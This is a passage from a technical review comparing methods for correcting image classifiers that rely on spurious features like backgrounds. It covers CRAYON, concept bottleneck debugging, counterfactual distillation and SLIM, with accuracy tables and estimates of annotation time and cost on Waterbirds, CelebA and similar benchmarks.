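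Lee and colleagues built a second version of CRAYON, called CRAYON-Pruning, that removes neurons instead of guiding saliency maps. The neurons produce the 2,048 numbers that enter the last layer, and each responds to a visual pattern, such as a beak or ripples. For each neuron, the researchers find the three training images that activate it most and draw a red rectangle where the activation peaks. For Waterbirds, they ask a worker whether the rectangle is on the bird's body. If the answer is no for most of a neuron's rectangles, CRAYON-Pruning removes the neuron. It then retrains the last layer on the training set with the ordinary prediction loss.

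| Dataset | Training images | Patches judged | Neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 2,060 | 1,034 |
| Biased CelebA | 20,200 | 4,627 | 1,871 |
| Backgrounds Challenge | 45,405 | 3,042 | 407 |

Lee and colleagues asked about fewer than 6,144 patches (three for each of 2,048 neurons) because the same patch often activates several neurons, and they asked about it only once. At 4.5 seconds per answer, judging the patches takes 2.6 hours for Waterbirds and 3.8 hours for the Backgrounds Challenge, which has more than nine times as many images. Computing time grows with the dataset, from about two minutes to over an hour.

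Only one worker sees each patch, but the vote corrects some mistakes. If workers are right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote over three patches is right 99% of the time. But each Waterbirds patch counts towards three neurons on average, so one wrong answer can affect several votes.

CRAYON-Pruning raised worst-group accuracy from 28.4% to 69.0% on Waterbirds. Like CRAYON-Pruning, deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, but it needs a balanced set of images. CRAYON-Pruning can use the skewed training set because it first removes most of the neurons that respond to the background.

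#### Why nearly every neuron needs a judgement

CRAYON-Pruning worked much less well when Lee and colleagues judged only a random subset of the neurons, and they recommend judging all of them. This is probably because many neurons carry the same information. Suppose ten neurons respond to water, and each adds 0.2 to the score for "waterbird", so a lake adds 2.0. If annotators judge half the neurons and CRAYON-Pruning removes five of the ten, retraining can double the weights of the other five, so that each adds 0.4 and the lake adds 2.0 again. Doubling them lowers the prediction loss because the background still matches the bird in 95% of the training images.

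Judging saliency maps for about 500 images was nearly enough, perhaps because each judgement changes weights that the network uses for all images. This takes 75 minutes, less than half the time needed for the patches. So the fixed number of neurons is no advantage over judging a sample of saliency maps, at least on Waterbirds.

#### Why it does little with many classes

On the Backgrounds Challenge, CRAYON-Pruning reduced the gap only from 13.0 to 12.2 points, compared with 12.9 for longer standard training. Lee and colleagues explain that a concept can be irrelevant to one class and relevant to another. For example, a network needs a neuron that responds to wheels to recognise vehicles, but may also use it to recognise dogs if the training images often show dogs next to cars. If workers see the wheels in pictures of vehicles, they judge the neuron relevant, and the network can go on using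 it for dogs. Workers who see the wheels in pictures of dogs judge it irrelevant, and pruning it makes vehicles harder to recognise. This problem hardly arises with Waterbirds, because water is background for both classes.

Asking about every pair of class and neuron would solve this problem, but ImageNet would require two million answers, more than it has training images. Limiting the questions to five features per class avoids most of this work, although the network may also use spurious features outside those five.

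### Concept bottleneck models

A *concept bottleneck model* (CBM) makes its prediction in two steps. A concept extractor φ first turns the image x into m scores, one for each concept, such as "hooked beak" or "beach". A simple layer h, usually linear, then turns the scores into a class:

$$x \;\xrightarrow{\;\phi\;}\; (c_1, \ldots, c_m) \;\xrightarrow{\;h\;}\; y$$

Each concept has an explanation people can understand, so they can see what the prediction depends on. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) used two models that find their concepts without human labels. PIP-Net learns about 100 to 200 concepts and explains each by image patches. Post-hoc CBM chooses about 10 to 30 concepts from a list of words and phrases.

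The user goes through the concepts and marks the unwanted ones. For PIP-Net, the screen shows the ten patches that activate a concept most and, on request, three whole images. For Post-hoc CBM, it shows only the words. Enouen and Galhotra then set the weights of the marked concepts to zero.

Removing spurious concepts often fails on its own, because the remaining concepts may carry the same information or be too weak to classify the images. Ordinary retraining can also restore the reliance on spurious features. On Waterbirds, Post-hoc CBM replaced the removed background concepts with "water" and "bamboo".

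#### Turning marked concepts into image weights

Enouen and Galhotra's retraining method, *CBDebug*, uses the marked concepts to estimate something like a group label for every training image. It has three steps:

1. **Label.** CBDebug records how strongly each marked concept is active in each image. If the user marked "beach" and "forest", every image gets two scores, v.
2. **Reweight.** It makes a copy of the dataset in which the class labels y are shuffled, so that they no longer go with the scores. A small classifier learns to tell shuffled pairs of y and v from real ones. If it gives a pair the probability η of being shuffled, the image gets the weight η/(1 − η).
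3. **Augment.** It adds unwanted concepts to images with low weights, for example by pasting a patch of bamboo onto a waterbird at sea, and keeps the class label.

The second step gives more weight to combinations that would be more common if class and background were unrelated. With perfect knowledge of the background, the weight is the number of images one would then expect, divided by the actual number. For waterbirds on land, the expected number is 1,113 × 3,554 / 4,795 = 825, and the actual number is 56. The next table compares these ideal weights with the average weights that CBDebug gave after one user's feedback:

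| Group | Images | Ideal weight | CBDebug's average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The concept scores only approximate the true backgrounds, so the correction is partial. Still, images with land backgrounds now make up 39% of the total weight of waterbirds, up from 5%, without anyone having to label training images.

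#### The user study

Six computer science graduate students marked concepts for both models on Waterbirds and on MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs and the spurious feature is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. The worst-group accuracies are averages over the six sessions, except in the first row:

| Training | PIP-Net: Waterbirds | PIP-Net: MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM: Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM: MetaShift |
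|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Removal only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removal, ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Reweighting without augmentation | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

CBDebug improved on the original model in all four cases. The largest gain was 26 points, for Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, but this only raised it to about the level of guessing, and results varied by 16 points between sessions. Some of the gains are possible without users. Learning from Failure, which uses a biased network to guess the exceptions, reached 75.4% and 56.0% with PIP-Net, even though Enouen and Galhotra tuned it without group labels.

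Users agreed much more about patches than about words. On Waterbirds, average agreement was 97.9% for PIP-Net's patches and 51.4% for Post-hoc CBM's words. If this is the share of concepts that two users answered alike, 51.4% is close to the 50% expected from coin tosses. The words included "metal" and "blackness", and a user who sees only the word has to guess what it refers to in a bird photograph.

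The users' task was also easier than a real search for spurious features, because they were given an explanation of shortcut learning with an example and were told that the word list contained potentially spurious candidates.

A language model can replace the user when the concepts are words. Enouen and Galhotra had GPT-3.5-turbo mark the concepts for Post-hoc CBM, and CBDebug then reached 58.3% on Waterbirds and 87.5% on MetaShift, about the same as with human users. Paying people to judge a list of words therefore seems hard to justify unless the task needs knowledge that a language model lacks.

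#### How long the marking takes

Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, timed a similar task. They added coloured squares to the training images of 100 bird species, with a different colour for each species, and trained a network that compares images with learned patches called prototypes. Then 31 crowd workers removed the prototypes that focused on the squares. On average, each worker removed 81 prototypes in 34 minutes, which costs less than $6 at $10 an hour. Validation accuracy fell by 0.5 points on average. The paper does not report worst-group accuracy, so it is unclear how much removing the prototypes helps the worst-performing groups.

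Their tool, Proto-RSet, avoids retraining the network. It keeps everything except the last layer fixed and works out in advance which last-layer weights w give a training loss of at most θ. Near the best weights w\*, these form an ellipsoid:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(w - w^*)^\top H \,(w - w^*) \;\le\; \theta - \ell(w^*)$$

Here ℓ is the loss, and H describes how fast it rises in each direction. Removing a prototype means setting its weight to zero, which leaves a flat slice of the ellipsoid. The tool picks new weights from this slice in seconds. In one example, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another, fairly different one. The same kind of compensation makes partial pruning ineffective.

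If the slice misses the ellipsoid, the tool warns that the prototype is indispensable. On a skin cancer classifier, Donnelly and colleagues removed nine prototypes without losing accuracy, but the tool blocked the removal of a tenth that also looked spurious. When they removed it anyway, test accuracy fell from 70.4% to 57.9%. Such a warning does not prove that a feature is legitimate, because the limit θ applies to the training loss, and the stronger a spurious correlation is in the training data, the more that loss rises without it.

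### Counterexamples: judging an altered image

In *counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD), people judge images that a generator has altered to change the network's prediction. Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, introduced the method, and Bender and colleagues developed it further in 2025. Each round has four steps:

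1. An image generator changes a training image, as little as possible, until the classifier gives a different answer.
2. A person compares the two images and decides whether the core feature has really changed.
3. If it has not, the altered image joins the training set with its original label. If it has, the 2025 version discards the image.
4. The developer retrains the classifier on the larger training set.

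Suppose a classifier relies on the background. The generator changes the classifier's prediction for a gull at sea from waterbird to landbird by replacing the sea with trees, without changing the gull. The annotator sees that the bird is still a gull, so the image becomes a new training example of a waterbird on land. CFKD can therefore create training images for a group that has none, which reweighting cannot do.

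Bender and colleagues also use the answers to choose the final model, based on *feedback accuracy*, the share of altered validation images in which the core feature really changed. This needs no group labels, but someone has to judge the altered validation images as well.

#### How many judgements, and from whom

The 2023 paper describes a test with a human teacher in which a network had to tell growing follicles from primordial ones in images of rat ovary tissue. Growing follicles have more layers of a certain type of cell, but they are also usually larger, and the network relied on size. The researchers judged 100 altered images in each of three rounds. At 4.5 seconds each, 300 judgements take about 23 minutes, though comparing two tissue images probably takes longer. Afterwards, the generator changed the prediction by removing cells instead of shrinking the follicle. The researchers had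 no test images in which size and follicle type were uncorrelated, so they give no accuracy for this experiment.

In most other experiments, a second network, called an *oracle* and trained on data without the spurious correlation, replaces the person. On CelebA portraits, the oracle evaluated 500 altered images per round for up to five rounds, or up to 12 when the correlation was perfect. A person would need about three hours to give 2,500 answers and seven and a half hours to give 6,000. The training set had 16,000 images, but a larger one would not necessarily require more answers, because the developer chooses the number per round.

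In 2025, Bender and colleagues compared four teachers using one round on artificial images of a square. The classifier had to judge the square's brightness and ignore the background's.

| Teacher | How it decides | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Asks a network trained without the correlation | Largest improvement |
| Human | Compares the two images | Improvement |
| Mask | Checks whether the change lies mainly on the square | Improvement |
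| Random | Accepts or discards with equal probability | Fell to chance level |

The results with the random teacher show that the extra images alone do not help, and that careless answers can ruin a classifier. In the 2023 experiments, human and oracle teachers gave similar results on portraits where brightness was the spurious feature. An option that takes less work also gave similar results. In it, an expert sees similar alterations grouped on a map and draws boxes around the wrong groups. This works only if the map separates different kinds of alteration.

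The main results of the 2025 paper come from the oracle. They are mean group accuracies:

| Task | Spurious feature | Original | DFR | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 52.1% | 94.5% |
| Smile | Opacity of a copyright tag | 51.3% | 53.0% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer cells | Hospital scanner and stain | 55.3% | 71.9% | 78.7% |
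| Follicle type | Follicle size | 65.9% | 73.3% | 83.9% |

CFKD beat DFR on every task, even though DFR had perfect group labels. But an average of 79% could come from three groups at 89% and one at 49%, so these figures are weak evidence of accuracy on the worst group. A developer who had an oracle would not need CFKD, and with a person answering instead, the figures would probably be lower, since the oracle did better than the human in the direct comparison.

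The image generator matters as much as the teacher. On the cancer images, CFKD reached 78.7% accuracy with the generator that Bender and colleagues recommend, but at most 55.3% with three others. Training and checking a generator also takes a fixed amount of work that saliency maps and neuron patches don't require.

### What the annotator has to decide

| Item to judge | Question | Number of questions |
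|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Is the highlight mainly on the object? | 500 images, two answers each, were nearly enough on Waterbirds |
| Neuron patch | Is the rectangle on the object? | Up to 6,144 for a ResNet-50 |
| Concept | Does this belong to the object? | About 10 to 200 |
| Altered image | Has the object itself changed class? | 100 to 500 per round in the 2023 experiments |

A neuron patch is about as easy to judge as a saliency map, because both involve judging a region of an image. A concept shown as patches is harder, since the user has to work out what ten patches have in common, but each answer applies to the whole dataset. To judge an altered image, the annotator has to know what defines the class, which anyone does for a smile but only an expert does for follicles.

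Neuron patches, like saliency maps, do not reveal reliance on features such as a tissue stain, which colours the object itself. Concepts named in words can describe such features because they do not have to refer to a place in the image. Post-hoc CBM used the concepts "male face" and "female face" to classify hair colour on CelebA, and after the language model's feedback, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%. This works only if the spurious feature is on the list of concepts, and a list of body parts, objects and textures would probably not include the size of a follicle.

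Altered images can reveal such a feature without anyone naming it first. In the follicle study, heat maps did not show what the network relied on, but the follicles visibly grew or shrank in the altered images. Small changes in brightness are harder to spot, and the 2023 paper acknowledges that in some portraits it is not obvious what the generator changed. The annotator can still answer correctly, because the question is only whether the hair remains blond.

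## The formats compared on the same data

Two papers each test more than one kind of human input on the same images. Lee and colleagues compare masks, boxes and yes-no judgements, and Xuan and colleagues compare yes-no judgements with group labels. No study appears to test all four formats on the same starting network, so an overall ranking must be based on these two comparisons and a few partial ones.

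### Masks, boxes and yes-no judgements

Lee and colleagues ran CRAYON and 12 other methods five times each on three datasets. These are the averages for the starting network and the most relevant methods:

| Method | Human input | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: mean of groups | Biased CelebA: worst group | Backgrounds Challenge: gap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | None | 28.4% | 72.1% | 32.6% | 13.0 |
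| JTT | None | 46.9% | 78.3% | 35.3% | 13.0 |
| LC | None | 61.7% | 80.4% | 65.0% | 13.4 |
| RRR | Masks | 54.0% | 82.3% | 42.2% | 10.7 |
| GradMask | Masks | 58.4% | 82.8% | 8.4% | 10.6 |
| GRADIA | Yes-no and masks | 60.9% | 83.2% | 41.8% | 11.3 |
| ActDiff | Masks | 64.6% | 84.5% | 41.3% | 11.7 |
| Bounding Box | Boxes | 66.4% | 85.9% | 33.3% | 9.8 |
| CRAYON | Yes-no on saliency maps | 72.3% | 85.2% | 83.3% | 8.5 |
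| CRAYON with pruning | Yes-no on saliency maps and neuron patches | 76.0% | 86.0% | 84.4% | 8.4 |

Yes-no judgements have a clear advantage over boxes only on some measures. On Waterbirds, they beat boxes by six points in accuracy on the worst group. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the runs varied by 0.9 points for CRAYON, which uses yes-no judgements, and 2.2 for boxes. But boxes did slightly better on mean accuracy across the four groups, and on the Backgrounds Challenge both methods correctly classified about 80.8% of the images with random backgrounds.

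The four mask-based methods had the same Waterbirds masks available, yet their worst-group accuracy ranged from 54.0% to 64.6%, a wider spread than the gap between the best of them and CRAYON. Each row gives the result for one format with one particular loss, so a better loss for masks could change the ranking.

Annotators supplied CRAYON's answers but not the masks and boxes. Lee and colleagues say this puts CRAYON at a disadvantage, which is probably true on Waterbirds.

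It is less clear which format the setup favoured on Biased CelebA. The constructed masks cover only the eyes and mouth, and the boxes around them also take in the nose and cheeks, where hair often falls. The yes-no question allowed any region that shows a smile. An annotator asked to outline everything that shows a smile might have drawn a more useful region than the constructed one, so the 50-point gap between boxes and yes-no judgements is a poor guide to how well hand-drawn regions would work.

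LC needs no human input for training. It corrects the network's class scores using the outputs of a second network. On Waterbirds it did better than three of the four mask methods, and on Biased CelebA it beat every method that used masks or boxes. But it did slightly worse than the starting network on the Backgrounds Challenge.

Adding neuron pruning raised CRAYON's average on Waterbirds to 76.0%, but the runs varied by 3.4 points. With saliency judgements on only 500 images, plus judgements on all the neurons, the combination reached 74.7% accuracy and took 3.8 hours of labelling, compared with 14.6 hours for the full version.

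### Yes-no judgements and group labels

Xuan and colleagues compare SLIM with methods that use group labels and with methods that try to do without them. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| Method | Human input for training | Waterbirds | CelebA | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 62.6% | 47.7% | 56.7% |
| JTT | None | 83.1% | 81.5% | 28.1% |
| EIIL | None | 83.5% | 81.7% | 72.3% |
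| Correct-N-Contrast (CnC) | None | 88.5% | 88.8% | 68.2% |
| DISC | List of possible spurious concepts | 88.7% | 85.7% | 73.4% |
| SLIM, training set | 120, 200 and 120 yes-no judgements | 89.1% | 89.4% | 79.1% |
| SLIM, validation set | 40, 70 and 40 yes-no judgements | 91.0% | 89.4% | 74.0% |
| SSA | Group labels, validation set | 89.0% | 89.8% | 61.7% |
| DFR | Group labels, validation set | 89.6% | 87.3% | 71.9% |
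| Group DRO | Group labels, training set | 89.9% | 88.9% | 66.8% |

On Waterbirds, everything from CnC to group DRO lies within three points, and the two versions of SLIM differ by almost as much. The results on CelebA are similarly close. These two datasets give little reason to prefer one format, or even to prefer human labels over CnC. However, CnC takes less of annotators' time but more computation. Its second stage of training processes 2 to 12 times the amount of data in the training set, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 times for SLIM's training-set version.

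The methods' results differ much more on ISIC. SLIM's training-set version is seven points ahead of DFR and 12 ahead of group DRO, even though group DRO had a label for every training image. This is possibly because the group labels record only coloured patches, while SLIM can also balance hair, rulers and other features that correlate with the diagnosis. JTT, which infers the groups, did far worse than standard training, so developers cannot assume that such methods will do no harm.

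The methods rank in a similar order on NICO, which has eight animals and eight surroundings. SLIM reached 78.0% with 40 judgements, compared with 73.3% for group DRO, 72.6% for CnC and 70.9% for DFR.

### Why the two tables cannot be joined

It is tempting to put CRAYON's 72.3% next to SLIM's 89.1% and conclude that SLIM is 17 points better. But standard training is 34 points lower in the first table than in the second, and the other methods that appear in both show similar gaps on Waterbirds:

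| Method | In CRAYON's comparison | In SLIM's comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 28.4% | 62.6% | 34.3 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.6% | 77.3% | 32.7 |
| JTT | 46.9% | 83.1% | 36.2 |
| CnC | 47.0% | 88.5% | 41.5 |

All of these are ResNet-50 networks, so the difference must come mostly from training. Lee and colleagues trained their starting network with a weak penalty on large weights, a setting that also had a large effect in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

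There is no simple correction for this. Comparing gains instead of final accuracies does not work, although JTT's gains were similar in the two comparisons (18.5 and 20.5 points). CRAYON gained 44 points, and adding those to SLIM's starting accuracy would give 107%. The share of errors removed is not comparable either, since JTT removed 26% of the worst group's errors in the first comparison and 55% in the second.

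The tables also cover different formats. CRAYON's comparison includes no method that trains on group labels. SLIM's comparison gives no accuracy figures for masks or boxes, and lists RRR, GRADIA, CRAYON and a box method only to show how many annotations they require.

Two results come closer to a common test because the networks had similar starting scores. CRAYON raised Lee and colleagues' ConvNeXt networks from 66.2% to 76.7%, while SLIM raised its network from 62.6% to 89.1%. This favours SLIM, but the networks have different designs, and CRAYON reused judgements about another network's saliency maps.

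The CRAYON and SLIM papers also both use ImageNet-9. Each starts from a network published with the Backgrounds Challenge and tests it on images with random backgrounds. CRAYON raised average accuracy from 78.3% to 80.9%. SLIM lowered it from 75.6% to 74.5% but raised the worst result from 55.3% to 68.1%. Lee and colleagues do not report a worst result for CRAYON on this dataset, so the two methods may have improved different things.

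#### Published baselines

Even the figures in SLIM's table don't all seem to come from the same experiment. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) reports the same Waterbirds accuracies for JTT and EIIL, with the same variation between runs. Independent experiments are unlikely to match so exactly, so the two papers probably share a source for these figures.

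The two papers report different results for standard training, which reached 80.1% for Joshi and colleagues. Against that baseline, JTT gains 3.0 points instead of 20.5, and SLIM gains 9.0 instead of 26.5. Part of the difference may come from Joshi and colleagues' careful search for training settings. They tried 16 random combinations for each method and chose among them by worst-group accuracy on group-labelled validation images. They found that a poor choice could lower the result by more than 70 points.

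The ranking of methods that use group labels also changes between the two papers. Group DRO reached 89.9% on Waterbirds in SLIM's comparison and 85.7% in the benchmark. PDE, which also needs group labels for the training set, reached 85.9% in SLIM's comparison and 90.3% in the benchmark. A lead of a point or two in either paper is therefore no reason to choose one method over another.

### Partial comparisons

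*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* corrects the same biased networks with five methods. Group DRO and DFR use group labels, and CFKD uses judgements of altered images. The other two, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, need group labels to find the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the spurious feature. P-ClArC then removes the component along that direction, and RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to it.

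CFKD improved results most consistently. Sidney Bender, who developed CFKD, is one of the study's two authors, so another team should repeat the comparison. Still, the setting is closer to practice than most, with little data and a validation set as skewed as the training set. The study doesn't include masks or boxes drawn by people, or yes-no judgements of saliency maps.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) compares masks and boxes directly. Its method, BAP, cuts out each bird and pastes it onto many random backgrounds. It averages the network's features over these pictures, which leaves mostly the features of the bird, and then trains the network to produce this average for that bird on any background. Finally, BAP trains a simple classifier to distinguish the two classes using the adjusted features.

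They tested BAP on Waterbirds-100%, where the background always matches the bird in training. The network was CLIP, which its developers had trained to match images with captions. Only the shape of the cut-out differs between the rows:

| Cut-out | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exact mask | 91.6% |
| Mask enlarged to include some background | 89.9% |
| Mask shrunk to lose some of the bird | 90.5% |
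| Bounding box | 82.5% |

Small errors in the masks hardly affected the score, but replacing the masks with boxes lowered it by nine points. When BAP pastes a box onto a new scene, it also copies some of the old background around the bird. In CRAYON's comparison, where the training used the regions differently, boxes did slightly better than the best mask method.

BAP also needs few masks. With 50 birds instead of about 5,000, worst-group accuracy stayed within about 3% of the full result, as long as each bird appeared on at least 16 backgrounds. Drawing 50 masks at 79 seconds each takes 66 minutes. Drawing boxes around 5,000 birds would take 9.7 hours and, if the box test used all the birds, give lower accuracy.

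Waterbirds is an easy test for BAP, however, because BAP's training pictures and the Waterbirds test pictures are both made by pasting birds onto scenes, using the same collections of each. Zaazou and Thomas still report gains of more than ten points over the unmodified networks on CounterAnimal, a set of unedited photographs. They acknowledge that the method does not work when the spurious feature is part of the object, as in CelebA.

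### Hours of labelling

With the times per image from "What one annotation costs", the labelling for Waterbirds comes to the following. The gain is in points of worst-group accuracy over the starting network in the same paper:

| Input | Images × judgements × seconds | Time | Worst-group accuracy | Gain | Gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM, validation set | 40 × 1 × 4.5 | 3 min | 62.6% → 91.0% | 28.4 | 568 |
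| SLIM, training set | 120 × 1 × 4.5 | 9 min | 62.6% → 89.1% | 26.5 | 177 |
| CRAYON, 500 images | 500 × 2 × 4.5 | 1.25 h | 28.4% → 69.7% | 41.3 | 33 |
| DFR, group labels | 1,199 × 1 × 4.9 | 1.6 h | 62.6% → 89.6% | 27.0 | 17 |
| CRAYON-Pruning | 2,060 patches × 1 × 4.5 | 2.6 h | 28.4% → 69.0% | 40.6 | 16 |
| Group DRO, group labels | 4,795 × 1 × 4.9 | 6.5 h | 62.6% → 89.9% | 27.3 | 4.2 |
| Boxes, extreme clicking | 4,795 × 1 × 7.0 | 9.3 h | 28.4% → 66.4% | 38.0 | 4.1 |
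| CRAYON, all images | 4,795 × 2 × 4.5 | 12.0 h | 28.4% → 72.3% | 44.0 | 3.7 |
| Masks, hand-drawn (RRR to ActDiff) | 4,795 × 1 × 79 | 105 h | 28.4% → 54.0–64.6% | 25.6–36.2 | 0.2–0.3 |

Better tools would change the times in the last rows of the table. A click-to-segment tool takes 14 to 34 seconds per mask, which would cut the total time for masks to between 19 and 45 hours. Drawing boxes by dragging their corners takes 25.5 seconds each, or 34 hours in total.

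GRADIA needs masks only for images where the network goes wrong, which were 39% of the images in Gao and colleagues' study. If the share were the same on Waterbirds, GRADIA would take 6 hours of judgements and 41 hours of drawing masks.

Gain per hour is not enough on its own to choose a method. It allows a fair comparison only between methods in the same paper, and it always favors the smallest labeling job because the first labels help most. Labeling the first 500 images for CRAYON gains 33 points per hour, while labeling the remaining 4,295 gains only 0.2 points per hour.

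The table leaves out labels used only for tuning. If a developer tunes SLIM on the 1,199 group-labelled validation images, its total labelling time rises to 1.8 hours. DFR is just as accurate and takes 1.6 hours, because it trains and tunes on the same labels. CnC also needs these 1.6 hours of labelling if the developer tunes it in the usual way. The total for Group DRO is 8.2 hours.

How much labelling time SLIM saves over DFR therefore depends on how many tuning labels SLIM needs. That number matters even more on CelebA, where group labels for the whole validation set take 27 hours and SLIM's 200 judgements take 15 minutes.

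### The number of images matters more than the format

CRAYON and SLIM ask people nearly the same question, yet CRAYON's full set of answers takes 80 times as long to collect. This table splits the difference between SLIM's 120 judgements and other inputs into its causes. Multiplying the last three columns gives the first:

| Input for all 4,795 images | Total time compared with SLIM | More images | More judgements per image | More seconds per judgement |
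|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group labels | 44 times | 40 times | Same | 1.1 times |
| Boxes | 62 times | 40 times | Same | 1.6 times |
| CRAYON's yes-no judgements | 80 times | 40 times | 2 times | Same |
| Hand-drawn masks | 702 times | 40 times | Same | 18 times |

The number of images is the largest factor in every row. If annotators worked on only 120 images in each format, yes-no judgements would take 9 minutes, group labels 10, boxes 14 and hand-drawn masks 158. Only masks would take much longer than the rest, and a click-to-segment tool could cut their time to between 28 and 68 minutes.

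This saving is useful only if the other formats also work with few images. There is good evidence that group labels do. Nam and colleagues' SSA reached 88.9% on Waterbirds with 120 group labels, almost the same as SLIM with 120 yes-no judgements. The two experiments used different images, and SSA's came from the balanced validation set, but both methods need few labels because they estimate the rest.

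There is less evidence for regions. BAP's result with 50 masks is encouraging. Training with Rao and colleagues' boxes on 1% of the images shifted the saliency maps noticeably but raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-100% only modestly. Nobody seems to have tested RRR, GradMask or ActDiff with masks on 120 ordinary Waterbirds images.

Expert labels can cost less in total than crowd labels if the experts judge far fewer images. SLIM's 120 judgements on ISIC cover 0.7% of the training set, so the full set has about 17,000 images. If crowd workers need 4.9 seconds to record whether a photograph contains a coloured patch, labelling every training image for group DRO would take 23 hours and cost $230 at $10 an hour. If experts are as fast as the crowd was on birds, the 120 judgements would take them nine minutes and cost $15 at $100 an hour.

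### What the labels add to methods that do without them

Standard training is an easy baseline to beat. A developer should also ask how much the labels add to the best method that does not train on them:

| Dataset | Method with yes-no judgements | Gain over the starting network | Best method without such input | Gain over that method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | CRAYON | 44.0 | LC | 10.7 |
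| Biased CelebA | CRAYON | 50.7 | LC | 18.3 |
| Backgrounds Challenge (reduction in gap) | CRAYON | 4.5 | FLAC | 1.2 |
| Waterbirds | SLIM, training set | 26.5 | CnC | 0.6 |
| CelebA | SLIM, training set | 41.7 | CnC | 0.6 |
| ISIC | SLIM, training set | 22.4 | EIIL | 6.8 |
| NICO | SLIM, training set | 66.1 | CnC | 5.4 |
| ImageNet-9 | SLIM, training set | 12.8 | CnC | 9.2 |

FLAC uses a second, biased network to push the main network's features away from the spurious ones.

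The advantage is much smaller in the last column, and it almost disappears for SLIM on Waterbirds and CelebA, the datasets on which researchers have developed most of the methods that infer groups. Human input can add more on the less familiar datasets.

CRAYON's larger lead is partly due to how poorly the rival methods did in that comparison. JTT and CnC rely on the starting network's mistakes, and they had few to use on the Backgrounds Challenge because the network misclassified only 2% of the training images.

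#### Harder datasets

Joshi and colleagues suspected that Waterbirds and CelebA are too simple, because they have only four groups and the network learns their spurious features very early. They added datasets with more classes and groups, and trained over 5,000 networks in total. The table shows the best worst-group accuracy for each kind of label. All the methods also used group-labelled validation images for tuning:

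| Dataset | Groups | Standard training | Inferred groups | Group labels, validation set | Group labels, training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4 | 80.1% | 91.6% | 90.6% | 90.3% |
| CelebA | 4 | 78.7% | 86.5% | 89.4% | 91.0% |
| UrbanCars | 8 | 56.8% | 80.5% | 81.9% | 84.3% |
| SpuCoAnimals | 8 | 39.0% | 64.9% | 66.5% | 70.1% |
| SpuCoSun | 16 | 29.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 69.9% |

Outside Waterbirds, methods that use group labels on the training set score about four or five points higher than the best method that infers the groups. Labeling the 42,000 training images in SpuCoAnimals would take 57 hours at 4.9 seconds each. Labeling its 2,100 validation images would take 2.9 hours, and the methods that train on those images come within four points of the ones that use training-set labels.

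Inferring the groups is also harder when the network learns the spurious feature slowly. In SpuCoSun, the classes are kinds of scene, such as homes or recreation areas, and the spurious features are objects. In one version, the object associated with recreation areas is always a golf ball. In the other, it can be a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball, so the network takes longer to learn the association.

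SPARE, which infers groups early in training, reached 66.3% with the single object, about the same as PDE with full group labels. With three objects, SPARE fell to 62.2%, while PDE reached 67.6% and simple balancing of the labelled groups reached 69.9%. Joshi and colleagues explain that the network already uses some core features by the time it has learned the varied objects, so its early predictions no longer separate the groups cleanly. Group labels help more in such cases because they do not depend on what the network learns first.

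#### A free improvement from whitening

The unlabelled baseline has recently become stronger as well. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, study the last step of classification, in which a linear classifier turns a network's features into a class. Developers normally add a penalty on large weights to this classifier. Expressed in terms of the independent directions in which the features vary, the penalty is

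$$\tau \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

where λ<sub>k</sub> is the variance along direction k, v<sub>k</sub> is how strongly the classifier relies on that direction once it has been scaled to a variance of 1, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the background varies with a variance of 9 and the bird's shape with a variance of 1. Relying on the bird's shape then costs nine times as much as relying equally on the background.

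*Whitening* rescales the features so that every direction has the same variance, which removes this preference. On Waterbirds, it raised the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-50 by 13.5 points without extra labels. It also helped on CelebA and improved DFR on Waterbirds. However, it assumes that the spurious feature has a large variance. It made no significant difference on a collection of sentence pairs where the spurious feature was a negation word.

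A developer can try whitening in a few minutes before paying for labels. On Waterbirds, whitening would close a substantial part of the gap between standard training and DFR, though not all of it if DFR also uses whitening.

### Stronger backbones

Most of these results come from ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet, a design from 2015. Newer networks could make the labels less valuable if they rely less on backgrounds to begin with. The results on Waterbirds are mixed:

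| Network | Source | Standard training | With human labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Lee and colleagues | 28.4% | 72.3% (CRAYON) | 44.0 |
| ConvNeXt | Lee and colleagues | 66.2% | 76.7% (CRAYON) | 10.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Xuan and colleagues | 62.6% | 89.1% (SLIM) | 26.5 |
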